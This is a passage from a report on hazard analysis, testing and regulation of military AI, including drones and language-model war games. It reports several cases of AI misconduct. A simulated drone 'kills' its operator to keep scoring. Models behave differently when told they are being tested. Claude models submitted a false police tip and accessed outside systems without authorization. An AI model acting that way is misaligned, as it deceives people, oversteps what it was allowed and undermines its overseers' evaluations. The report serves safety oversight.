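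*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) sets out the method's four stages. For the drone, engineers would first name a loss, such as a civilian's death, and a hazard that can lead to it. The hazard here is that the drone is about to attack something no commander meant to attack. Next they would draw a diagram of who or what controls what. The commander gives the operator an area and a time, the operator launches the drone, the autopilot steers it, and the recognition program reports matches to the autopilot. Once jamming cuts the link, no arrow in the diagram leads back to the operator, and the autopilot is the only controller left.

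The engineers then take each command and ask how it could do harm. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) lists four ways, which apply to the autopilot like this:

| How a command becomes unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give it | The autopilot does not break off when the drone leaves its assigned area |
| The controller gives it when it shouldn't | The autopilot orders an attack on a farmer's lorry |
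| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The autopilot orders an attack before a second image has confirmed the match |
| It lasts too long or stops too soon | The autopilot keeps searching until something matches |

According to *From Silos to Systems* (2024), a complete entry names the controller, the command, the way it goes wrong, the circumstances and the hazard. The last row would then read, "The autopilot continues its search for too long when jamming has cut the link and civilian vehicles are nearby, so the drone may attack an unintended target."

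Finally, the engineers ask why this would happen. The search ends only when the recognition program finds a match, and the program mistakes a lorry for a tank once in a thousand looks. The engineers can therefore require the autopilot to stop searching after a fixed number of looks. If the ministry accepts a 1% chance of a false match while a lorry is in view, the limit is ten looks, because 1 − 0.999<sup>10</sup> is about 1%.

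A drone that stops after ten looks might be useless. The engineers could instead require a heat sensor to agree with the camera, or recommend keeping the drone away from civilian traffic. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) proposes a constraint like the last one for AI models in general. If a model becomes too capable for its safeguards, the system must either upgrade the safeguards or restrict the model to what they can cover. Under the US Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons, a weapon that can't finish its engagement within the time and area its commander intended must break off or get input from an operator. A jammed drone can't contact an operator, so it would have to break off.

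STPA reveals this problem only if the people drawing the diagram know about both the error rate and the circling. It also doesn't estimate how likely a failure is, so developers need tests for that.

### Simulations, attackers and staged trials

In 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who ran AI testing for the US Air Force, described a simulated drone that earned points for destroying air defences. The drone "killed" its operator because the operator kept stopping it from scoring. When the Air Force forbade that, the drone destroyed the control tower instead. Hamilton explained that this was a thought experiment after newspapers around the world had reported it as fact. War on the Rocks' *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?* argues that even a real simulation would have been no reason to abandon such drones, since testers run simulations to find this kind of behaviour.

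Hamilton also said the Air Force didn't need to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible. This seems right, because anyone who examined the scoring rule could have predicted it. Simulation is more useful for problems that are hard to reason out, such as what a drone does when fog, jamming and a low battery coincide. A simulator can run millions of flights cheaply, but it contains only what its programmers thought to include, so a drone that flies perfectly in simulation may still hit a wall in a real city.

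Adversarial testing partly makes up for this by paying people to try to defeat the system. The Marines who fooled a camera with a cardboard box didn't need to know anything about its software. Testers who do know the software can look for weaknesses more systematically, for example by finding the smallest change to a lorry's paint that makes the program classify it as a tank.

Staged trials bring the system towards real use in steps. A drone might fly in a simulator, then without a warhead over an empty range, then with a warhead against old vehicles, and finally on a few real missions under tight restrictions. At each step the developer can compare the results with predictions based on the previous step. A large difference matters even if nothing goes wrong, because it means the engineers don't understand the system as well as they thought.

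### How much a clean record proves

If the chance of an unintended attack is *p* on each flight, the chance of *n* flights without one is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If a tester sees no unintended attacks in *n* flights, the 95% upper bound on *p* is the value that makes this chance 5%. Setting (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the upper bound is about 3/*n*.

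After 3,000 trials with no unintended attack, the upper bound on the rate of such attacks is 1 in 1,000. If an army then used the drone 10,000 times, about ten unintended attacks would still be consistent with the tests. The true rate might be far lower, but the trials can't show that. To lower the bound to 1 in a million, the developer would need three million trials with no unintended attack.

If one of the 3,000 trials fails, the bound rises to about 1.6 in 1,000. The developer will presumably fix the fault, but the trials were run on the program as it was before the fix. Their value as evidence for the new version depends on how sure the engineers are that the fix changed nothing else.

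Testers also cannot try every combination of conditions. If ten conditions matter, such as light, rain, jamming and traffic, and each has four levels, there are 4<sup>10</sup> = 1,048,576 combinations. At 20 flights a day, trying each one once would take more than 140 years. Testers therefore select which combinations to fly. A few dozen flights can include every pair of levels for any two conditions, which catches any fault that needs only two conditions. But any three conditions have 64 combinations of levels, so 30 flights cover fewer than half of them. The circling drone needed at least three things to coincide: jamming, a lorry in view and a long search.

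The 3/*n* rule also assumes that trials are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't help predict the next. Test flights rarely meet this condition, because many share a range, a day's weather, a set of target vehicles and a version of the software. Suppose the developer flew its 3,000 trials over 30 days, 100 a day. If the weather determines whether all of a day's flights succeed or fail, the developer effectively has 30 trials, and the bound is about 10%. More generally, with *m* flights a day and a correlation of *r* between their results, *n* flights are equivalent to roughly *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*) independent ones. A correlation of only 0.1 reduces 3,000 flights to about 275 and raises the bound to 1.1%, eleven times the 0.1% calculated by assuming independence.

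Researchers who test AI models have the same problem. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) collected about 380,000 answers from eight models, but used only 151 scenarios. Because answers to the same scenario tend to be alike, the researchers treated each scenario, rather than each answer, as one unit of evidence.

Finally, the bound applies only to conditions like those in the trials, and an adaptive enemy will look for others.

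### Language models in war games

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, are harder to test than recognition programs. Testers can check whether a program has correctly told a tank from a lorry, but experts can disagree about the best response to a blockade. Researchers therefore give models invented crises and measure what they tend to do.

Jensen and colleagues summarise two 2024 studies that began much of this work. Rivera and colleagues had models lead invented nations. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues tested models in a scenario of a crisis between the United States and China, and found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts.

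In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Toby Drinkall of the Oxford Internet Institute adapted Rivera's set-up to targeting and tested GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1, each in 30 simulations of an air conflict. In each simulation, one model played all six nations, and each nation chose up to three actions per turn for 14 turns. The 30 available actions ranged from sending messages to bombing a hospital.

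Every model attacked purely civilian targets in some simulations. Gemini-2.5 did so in 16.7% of them, GPT-4o in about a third and LLaMA-3.1 in 66.7%. The attacks also became more harmful. Drinkall gave each kind of civilian or dual-use target an expected death toll based on past attacks. The average toll per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. The choice of model made much more difference than the region of the conflict.

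These rates probably overstate what a real planning aid would do. Half of the available actions were military strikes, which Drinkall accepts may have encouraged aggression, and the models were playing governments rather than advising officers. But the attacks were clustered, so a small test could miss them. Gemini-2.5 averaged 0.9 civilian strikes per simulation, and all 27 came from five simulations. A developer who ran ten simulations would have roughly a one-in-six chance of seeing none.

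In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models play 21 nuclear crises against each other or against copies of themselves. Each turn, a model announced its intended action and then chose an action, which could be different. Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini 3 Flash in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Full-scale nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because random accidents in the game made its already extreme choices worse. No model ever made a concession, although the menu offered eight, from a minimal one to complete surrender.

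GPT-5.2's behaviour depended heavily on whether the game had a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Without a deadline, it also lost every game against the other two models. The number of games is small, and the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate their effect from that of other details in the scenarios. Still, a developer who tested GPT-5.2 only without deadlines would have called it cautious, even though a military headquarters constantly works to deadlines.

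Jensen and colleagues tested more models on simpler questions. Each model read a scenario and picked from a list of options, five times per prompt. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers, and nearly all of these were threats. The five answers were all the same for only 43% of prompts. For 24% of prompts, the same model picked a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asks such a model only once can't tell whether it would answer differently if asked again.

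The wording of the question also affects the answer. In the same study, the nuclear options came up in 31% of answers when North Korea was the country deciding and in 10% when it was the United States. This may partly reflect real differences in doctrine, so it isn't necessarily a fault. Differences caused by language are harder to excuse. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models the last move of a fixed game and varied only the language. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Several models had refused to answer when researchers asked them directly about using nuclear weapons, yet they all took part when the same decision was a move in an academic game. A developer therefore can't treat a refusal in one test as proof that a model will refuse elsewhere. Models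 may also act differently when they recognise a test. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026), Chupilkin found that one sentence announcing an alignment test cut 20 models' average willingness to start a war by 13 points out of 100.

None of these experiments estimates how often a fielded product will give dangerous advice. They used general-purpose models, and Jensen and colleagues warn that a product with its own instructions, documents and tools may behave differently and needs its own evaluation. Four of that study's seven authors work for Scale AI, the company behind Defense Llama, but Defense Llama was not among the eight models tested. The experiments do suggest that Scale AI and its competitors should vary the deadline, country, language, session length and number of times they ask in their own tests.

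### What the developer should hand over

A developer's findings are of little use to an army that never receives them. The army needs at least five things:

- The operating envelope that the developer proposes, with numbers wherever a number would change what someone does. The Army's warning about the Patriot's clock lacked such a number.
- The known failure modes, how often each one occurred, and what it looks like to an operator. For the drone, this would include both the one false match per thousand looks and the circling, on the same page.
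- The test evidence, including the failures and the conditions that nobody tried. "3,000 clean flights" and "3,000 clean flights over one range in dry weather" justify different decisions.
- A version history showing what changed, when, and which tests the developer repeated afterwards. Without it, nobody can tell whether a test report describes the program now on the drone.
- A contact who answers at night, can reach the engineers, and has the security clearance to hear what happened. This person should also warn every other unit when one of them reports a fault.

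The ministry needs all of this before it decides whether to approve the system. An operator needs perhaps one page of it. The developer should help write that page because its engineers know which details matter.

### What the Pentagon now requires

American policy covers part of this list. *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), a September instruction from the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense), holds development teams accountable for AI-generated code. It treats such code as "unverified input", which reviewers must check for safety implications, logical errors and subtle bugs before it goes into a product. It also states that using AI absolves neither the developer nor the government. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, reads the instruction as suggesting that personnel could be held responsible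 if things go badly.

Several other provisions resemble items on the handover list. Development teams must record the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software. The armed services and defence agencies must set performance benchmarks for anything that uses AI, check that it meets them before deployment, and monitor it in operation. Vendors must report critical or actively exploited vulnerabilities within a set time as a condition of deployment. Contracts must give the government enough intellectual property and data rights to maintain and modify the software, according to ExecutiveGov.

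However, the instruction exempts software that the Pentagon funds as research or as a prototype until it moves into acquisition or operational use, so an experimental drone program could reach that point without the records. The record-keeping rule refers to models that "generate or test software", and it's unclear whether this includes a recognition model inside a weapon. Code.mil's *AI & Agentic Workflow Design and Governance*, Pentagon guidance for programmers, describes a clearer idea from a draft instruction, an "AI bill of materials" that records AI models and their training data. A vulnerability usually means a weakness that an attacker can exploit, so a program that mistakes harvesters for tanks without any attacker may not count. A contract should therefore require vendors to report unexpected behaviour as well as vulnerabilities.

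### Why a developer might keep quiet

Companies often have real trade secrets to protect, since a full list of training data or the source code would help a competitor. But an army can use an error rate without seeing either, just as a pilot can use a stall speed without the wing's design files. Protecting trade secrets is therefore a much better reason to withhold the model itself than to withhold information about how it fails.

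A list of failure modes would also help the enemy, so a developer has good reason to restrict who sees it. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) makes a similar argument about civilian systems. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, did not name most of the organisations whose websites Claude had misused, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It did notify the government agencies involved, which matters most for safety.

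Sometimes a developer has nothing to pass on because it never sees how the army uses its product. The September instruction bars staff from entering non-public information into AI services outside the Pentagon's own systems. Where programmers use approved AI services on the department's software, the contract must guarantee that government data and prompts do not reach outside models. These rules are sensible protections against leaks, but they also mean that a model maker won't learn from mistakes on a classified network unless someone inside writes them up and sends out a version it can read. The reporting contact therefore needs a counterpart in the ministry.

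The commercial incentives may be the hardest to fix. A company that looks hard for faults and reports them can lose a contract to one that barely looked, since both can truthfully say they have reported every fault they know of. War on the Rocks points out that companies will be less open if every reported problem leads to calls to stop development. That is a fair point, but it doesn't justify continuing with a system whose problems nobody can fix. Buyers could reduce the disadvantage of reporting faults by paying for the search, requiring the same tests from every bidder, and treating an empty list of failure modes as a bad sign.

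### A false tip to the police

A developer can be slow to notice unplanned behaviour even when it has all the records, as a recent civilian case shows. On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was making up example tasks and performing them on randomly chosen web pages. One was a Philadelphia police page asking for information about an unsolved murder. Claude submitted the page's form, writing that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area". The page contained no description of a suspect, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

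Anthropic had told Claude never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that the instructions did not rule out submitting forms. An hour of hazard analysis might have caught this gap, since a program that clicks through random pages could obviously submit a form on a live website. The police website marked Claude's false tip as spam, and it never reached an investigator.

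Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude submitted it, and told the police nine days later, on 7 October. The police called the two-month delay "unacceptable". A strict reporting deadline would have shortened only the nine days. For Anthropic to find the tip sooner, someone would have had to check the transcripts earlier, or the software would have had to raise an alarm whenever Claude submitted a form. Anthropic stopped the test and added a validation step for future ones, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. It later cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

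Another slow discovery involved Claude models, which gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests earlier in 2026. The first incident happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months, according to a letter from Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts on 23 July, two days after its competitor OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. This timing suggests that one developer's report can prompt another to look for similar failures, which is a good argument for sharing such reports across the defence industry too.

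Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that, on the day Anthropic published its account, US officials said they were now requiring AI companies to notify affected parties of security incidents involving their models. Anthropic could search for such incidents because it was running its own model and had kept the transcripts. The developer of a targeting aid on a classified network may have no transcripts, in which case the armed service would have to do the search.

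## What must the armed service settle before fielding a system?

Once an armed service has the developer's error rates and test reports, it must decide whether to use the system, under what conditions, and who will accept the remaining risk. It must also state in advance which changes would invalidate that decision, because the software, the enemy and the surroundings will all change. The United States' 2023 directive on autonomous weapons sets out a detailed public procedure for much of this.

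### The two American reviews

If the drone that circles after losing its link were an American project, the Department of Defense directive would require three senior officials to approve it before formal development, which starts roughly when engineers have finished a preliminary design. The officials are the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The drone would need approval again before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research.

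In the first review, the officials examine plans and verify, among other things, that the weapon's way of choosing targets accounts for risks to non-targets and that the service has a test plan and a preliminary legal review. This is the best time to catch the circling problem, because the integrator can still change the design easily.

Testers then have to analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior". The directive gives no method for this, but it does contain the useful idea of tracking a system's operating states and the ways it can move between them. The drone might have four states: approaching, searching, attacking and returning. Losing the link moves it from approaching to searching, and it can then leave searching only by attacking. A tester who drew this as a diagram would probably ask how long the search can last. If an update changes the moves between states, testers may have to repeat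 the operational tests on the whole system. Mapping the states helps testers anticipate surprises that come from the design's own logic, but it helps much less with an inventive enemy, whose actions the diagram doesn't cover.

In the second review, the officials look for evidence that the plans worked, and two of their checks concern unexpected behaviour. The service must have a monitoring regime that can identify changes in the weapon's surroundings, data or use that could contribute to failures. It must also have demonstrated that it can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. The directive doesn't specify how quickly. If an army launches 100 drones a night and needs two weeks to correct a fault, it will launch 1,400 faulty drones in the meantime unless it grounds them. The service should therefore decide before fielding how long a correction may take, and whether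 to keep using the weapon until the fault is fixed.

An approval covers only what the officials reviewed. If the algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures later differ substantially, the weapon needs both reviews again. The directive doesn't define "substantially". A drone unit that retrains its program overnight changes the algorithm, but the unit is unlikely to send each new version to three senior officials in Washington. A service could set a measurable threshold, for example by requiring a new review whenever an update raises the rate of false matches on civilian vehicles above the approved figure.

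### Which official does what

The directive spreads the work over many offices. Their main duties concerning unexpected behaviour are:

| Office | Duty |
|---|---|
| Under secretary for policy | Takes part in both reviews and oversees the policy |
| Vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Takes part in both reviews |
| Under secretary for research and engineering | Takes part in the first review and oversees standards for developmental testing |
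| Under secretary for acquisition | Takes part in the second review and ensures that guidance requires services to document exemptions |
| Director of operational testing | Oversees standards for realistic tests and sets standards for collecting data after fielding |
| Chief digital and AI officer | Issues guidance on testing AI |
| General counsel | Coordinates on the legal reviews |
| Armed services | Design, test and monitor the weapon, certify its operators and arrange legal reviews |
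| Combatant commanders | Use the weapon in line with its design, testing and approval |

The armed service, the research under secretary and the director of operational testing have to coordinate on monitoring. Each can assume that another is watching the data, so the service should name one officer to receive it. The directive also makes no one responsible for withdrawing an approval when monitoring reveals a problem. It places no duties on companies, so the service has to write anything it needs from them into the contract, including access to monitoring data and a deadline for corrections.

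Some of these offices may not have enough people or money. The White House's budget request for this year would cut the operational testing office by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). In October the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of ten officials, each working on a different military AI project. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment. The survey doesn't establish how common the problem is, because the Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects and some of the ten were at an early stage. Even so, monitoring is easiest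 to plan early, while engineers can still change what the system records.

### Weapons and software that skip the reviews

Several kinds of autonomous weapon don't need the senior reviews. The most important are weapons that defend a base, ship or vehicle against sudden or massed attacks, as long as an operator supervises them and they target objects rather than people. The Phalanx qualifies, and a Patriot battery guarding a base against missiles probably does too. The exemption is reasonable because missiles leave little time to respond, but it assumes that the operator can step in before the damage becomes unacceptable, which the Patriot crews of 2003 didn't manage to do. Exempt weapons still need testing, trained operators and a legal review.

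The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need, and the directive sets no time limit on a waiver. The waiver clause doesn't mention the separate chapter on testing, so the testing duties appear to still apply, although a service in a hurry may have little time for them. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

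The exclusion of systems that are not weapons can depend on where software is installed. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapon systems that point out or rank potential targets for an operator. A ranking program therefore falls under the testing rules when it is part of a missile launcher, but not when it runs on an analyst's computer.

*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. This would close the gap, but someone would have to decide which software counts as targeting software, because weather forecasts and translation programs also contribute to strikes. A reasonable rule might be to include only software whose output names, ranks or locates a potential target.

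A service can assess a system without waiting for a new definition. At a congressional hearing in September 2026, the military ethicist Joseph Chapa suggested asking whether a system relies on statistical inference, what happens when it fails in a particular environment, and whether anyone can audit its decisions afterwards (Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026)). These questions apply equally to target lists and drones. Monitoring a target list also requires data on whom the resulting strikes harmed. A Pentagon inspector general's review published in May found that funding had ended for a platform that managed such data.

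### An overdue update

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. Military Times was still citing the 2023 text two weeks after the deadline, and no updated version had become public by early December.

An unpublished update to the directive is possible, since NDTV reported that the Pentagon approved its new targeting doctrine in April without disclosing it. However, the law requires the secretary to tell the defence committees about any change within 30 days, so some members of Congress would know. Until a new text appears, a service has to plan around the 2023 version without counting on it to last.

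The memorandum gives some idea of what an update might contain. It requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as people being able to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. It also requires them to be robust, including outside their intended operating conditions. If the update includes this requirement, a service might have to show how the drone behaves in a snowstorm even if it never plans to fly the drone in one. The memorandum also orders a separate policy on AI in national security systems, which could cover decision-support software. Finally, the memorandum limits vendors' power to disable or change systems in use.

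The memorandum carefully defines "AI incident response", including preparation, detection and recovery, but oddly the term appears nowhere else in the public text. It may appear in the planned classified annex.

### Accepting the risk that remains

After testing, someone has to accept whatever risk is left. The directive refers to Military Standard 882E, the Pentagon's system safety standard. Engineers using it rate each hazard by severity, from negligible to catastrophic, and by probability, from frequent to improbable. Any death counts as catastrophic, and there is a further probability level for hazards that engineers have eliminated. A table converts the two ratings into a high, serious, medium or low risk.

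Suppose the drone's wrongful attack on a lorry would kill the driver, which makes the hazard catastrophic, and that a civilian lorry comes into view on one flight in 50. If the drone circles for a thousand looks, the chance of a false match is 63%. The chance of a wrongful attack is then 0.02 × 0.63, or about 1.3% per flight. Because the drone flies only once, this is also the probability over its lifetime. In the standard's example numerical bands, anything from 1% to 10% counts as "probable", and a catastrophic hazard that is probable is a "high" risk. If the integrator limits the search to ten looks, the chance of a wrongful attack falls to 0.02 × 0.01, or 1 in 5,000. That counts as "remote", which lowers the risk to "serious".

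The rating determines who can accept the risk. In American practice, the service's top acquisition official can accept a high risk, the executive in charge of a group of programmes a serious one, and the programme manager anything lower. A representative of the users must formally agree before anyone accepts a high or serious risk. This rule is valuable because it requires someone to tell the future users about the lorries before the drone arrives.

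The table's categories are also broad. "Remote" covers probabilities from 1 in 1,000 down to 1 in a million. If an army flies 10,000 drones, the first rate means about ten wrongful attacks and the second means 0.01, but both get the same rating. A fleet of that size with the ten-look limit would make two. A service should write the expected number of deaths across the whole fleet next to the rating. It should also record how many people a single failure could kill, since the table rates both one death and fifty deaths as catastrophic. The test evidence must also support the probability rating. If test flights support only an upper bound of 1.1%, engineers can't use those flights to justify calling the hazard remote.

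The standard treats software separately because engineers can't estimate its failure rate as they would a pump's. Instead, they assess how much control the software has. If it controls something lethal and nobody can intervene, they must analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. If they don't finish this work, they must record the risk as high. This approach suits the drone's autopilot, whose code an engineer can read, but is less suited to the recognition program. An engineer can learn very little about what that program will mistake for a tank by reading its millions of internal numbers.

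In *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), Alexander Blanchard and colleagues suggest a broader assessment, adapted from a framework used by the UN's climate panel, in which risk depends on the hazard, who is exposed to it, how vulnerable they are, and how people respond. The drone's false matches are the hazard. Exposure is low in an empty desert and high beside a motorway. Vulnerability depends on things like the distance to a hospital, and the response includes how quickly anyone notices a wrongful strike. The same drone could therefore be acceptable in one place but not in another.

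Blanchard and colleagues also argue that the armed forces should not set the tolerable level of risk alone, because civilians bear much of it. That seems right in principle, but they acknowledge how hard it is to say who belongs to the community that should decide. Farmers in the valley where the drone will fly are unlikely to have a say in the decision. Until someone solves this, a service can at least assess exposure and vulnerability in each place where it plans to use the weapon.

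### A named person and a safety case

Britain's rules on military AI are in JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024), a directive from the Ministry of Defence. Unlike the American directive, it applies to AI throughout the ministry, including systems that aren't weapons, such as software that helps an analyst draw up a target list. Each defence organisation must have a senior officer for responsible AI. Teams have to assess ethical risks throughout a system's life, and riskier systems need more senior approval.

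JSP 936 works alongside an older British system of duty holders, who are named people personally accountable for risks to life from the activities they control. In military aviation they range from the head of the service to station commanders. A duty holder must stop an activity unless satisfied that the risk is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. Much of the evidence for this judgement comes from a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment.

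The role of aviation duty holder owes much to an accident over Afghanistan. On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked and reached a hot pipe. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had finished the aircraft's safety case only the year before. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the safety case had missed the danger, and that a competent one would probably have prevented the deaths.

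Haddon-Cave blamed all three organisations involved. BAE had left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified, and didn't make this clear to its customer. The ministry's project team handed over too much of the thinking and failed to check the result. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved work that it hadn't properly examined. Many people involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for over 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

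A service that buys an autonomous weapon could easily repeat this. It might receive a thousand pages from the developer, hire a consultant who checks only that the documents exist, and field the weapon because nothing has gone wrong so far. Haddon-Cave wanted shorter documents that focus on the main risks and are written with help from the people who run the aircraft. A duty holder who can't explain on one page why the drone's search stops after ten looks isn't ready to accept the risk.

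A single accountable person also makes it harder for everyone to assume that somebody else has checked. More people sign the American reviews, which brings in more kinds of expertise but makes it easier to share the blame. The British arrangement fits autonomous weapons imperfectly, however, because duty holders mostly deal with accidents that endanger service personnel or the public, while targeting rules govern attacks on an enemy. A drone that destroys the wrong lorry raises both safety and targeting problems, so the ministry has to decide in advance whether the duty holder or those responsible for targeting must deal with it.

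### Legal review of a weapon that keeps changing

Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon, means or method of warfare in some or all circumstances. The United States hasn't joined the protocol, but it has reviewed its weapons under its own policy since the 1970s. Relatively few states are known to have a regular procedure for these reviews, and they rarely publish the results.

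The lawyers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether soldiers can direct it at a specific military target. The answers for a rifle stay the same for decades, but the last answer for the drone depends on how often its recognition program confuses lorries with tanks in the places where the army will use it. The lawyers therefore need the developer's test results and the operating envelope. An update can undermine their conclusion without visibly changing the drone.

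The American directive also requires legal reviews of modifications, but doesn't say how small a change can be before it no longer needs one. If every update needed a ten-day review, a unit that updated its drones weekly would receive each new version before lawyers had finished reviewing the last. But without any review of updates, the unit would soon be using a different weapon from the one originally approved.

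The lawyers could approve a range of changes in advance. They could approve the drone for certain targets and surroundings, as long as its false-match rate stays below a set figure on a fixed collection of pictures of civilian objects. Testers could run each update against the collection overnight, and only an update that failed or added a new kind of target would go back to the lawyers. The collection would need recent pictures from the area where the drones fly, as well as old ones to check whether retraining had made the program misidentify objects it used to get right. The test still wouldn't catch errors involving objects that nobody had thought to photograph.

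### The Coons–Reed bill

Congress may turn much of the American procedure into law. On 8 June 2026 the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*. Like the directive, it would require one review early in development and another before fielding, but it would cover "artificial intelligence capabilities" as well as autonomous weapons. The service would also need a monitoring regime for both.

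Under the bill, the under secretary for research and engineering would carry out both reviews, consulting the vice chairman on the second. At present, the under secretaries for policy and acquisition are also involved. The research under secretary's job includes promoting new military technology, so the bill would give more of the reviewing to an office that has an interest in the systems' success.

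The bill sorts systems into two levels. A weapon belongs in Level 1 if its failure would pose little or no risk to human life or safety, and in Level 2 if the risk would be moderate to high. An AI capability belongs in Level 2 if it uses personal data protected by certain US privacy laws, or if its failure would severely affect the Pentagon's ability to carry out the capability's mission. Danger to life is not a criterion for AI capabilities, so a program that occasionally lists a civilian as a fighter could end up in Level 1 if it otherwise does its job. This looks like a drafting mistake, because the same part of the bill gives harm to civilians as a reason for having levels. The reviews are the same for both levels.

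Under the bill, approval would last three years, whereas the directive's approvals have no expiry date. Older systems that had never been reviewed would need a review too. This would be a real improvement for weapons that rarely change. But a drone updated weekly would go through about 156 versions in three years, and the bill treats "substantially similar" variants as approved. Its safety would therefore depend much more on the monitoring than on the expiry date.

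The bill's effect on decision-support software depends on an exception, also found in the directive, for "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems". A Pentagon lawyer could argue that this exempts target lists, chatbots and everything else that doesn't fire. On that reading, the rules on AI capabilities would apply to little more than the AI inside weapons.

The narrower reading of the exception seems better. The bill introduces its exceptions as categories of autonomous weapon systems, so they arguably don't apply to AI capabilities at all. It also puts AI that uses protected health records in Level 2, which would make little sense if the bill covered only weapons. Still, a service that wanted to avoid a review could argue for the broader reading, and Congress could rule that reading out by stating that the exception doesn't apply to software that proposes targets.

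Other exceptions in the bill are wider than the directive's. The bill would exempt operator-supervised air-defence weapons from its testing requirements as well as its reviews, although the directive's testing rules would presumably still apply. It would also allow weapons that no human continuously monitors if the secretary finds them safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives and no congressional defence committee objects within 30 days. During a conflict or for a compelling national interest, the under secretary could "temporarily" waive an updated legal review "for longer than one year", though the drafters may have meant "no longer than".

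The Senate Armed Services Committee put similar language into its draft of the annual defence bill, completed on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association, the committee's version would require fail-safe mechanisms and records of how a system selected its targets. It would also create a central repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which would let one service learn from problems with another's drones.

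None of this was law by mid-November. Congress still had to negotiate and pass the final defence bill, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called its future uncertain. The provisions may well return if the final bill omits them, because Democrats won the Senate in November and Reed is in line to chair the Armed Services Committee from January, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

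### When delay is also a risk

The Pentagon's leadership has been moving in the other direction, at least for defences against drones. On 28 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo to speed up their approval. Under the memo, ExecutiveGov reports, commanders should weigh the risk of delay as well as the risk of using a system, and anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. If an official doesn't answer within 30 days, the requester must tell the secretary's office. Legal reviews of counter-drone weapons should generally take no more than ten days once the lawyers have the information they need.

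Armed services have strong reasons to field systems quickly. Drones cause an estimated 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. Ukraine expects to build eight to ten million drones this year. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, admitted that the United States had been "caught flat-footed" (Hindustan Times' *U.S. Was Unprepared for Drone Warfare, Pentagon’s Emil Michael Says*). Even bases thousands of kilometres from the front are vulnerable, as Ukraine showed in June 2025 when it smuggled drones into Russia in lorries and hit bombers there. Delay also causes deaths that are easy to overlook, because investigators look into a death that a weapon caused but rarely into one that an unapproved weapon would have prevented.

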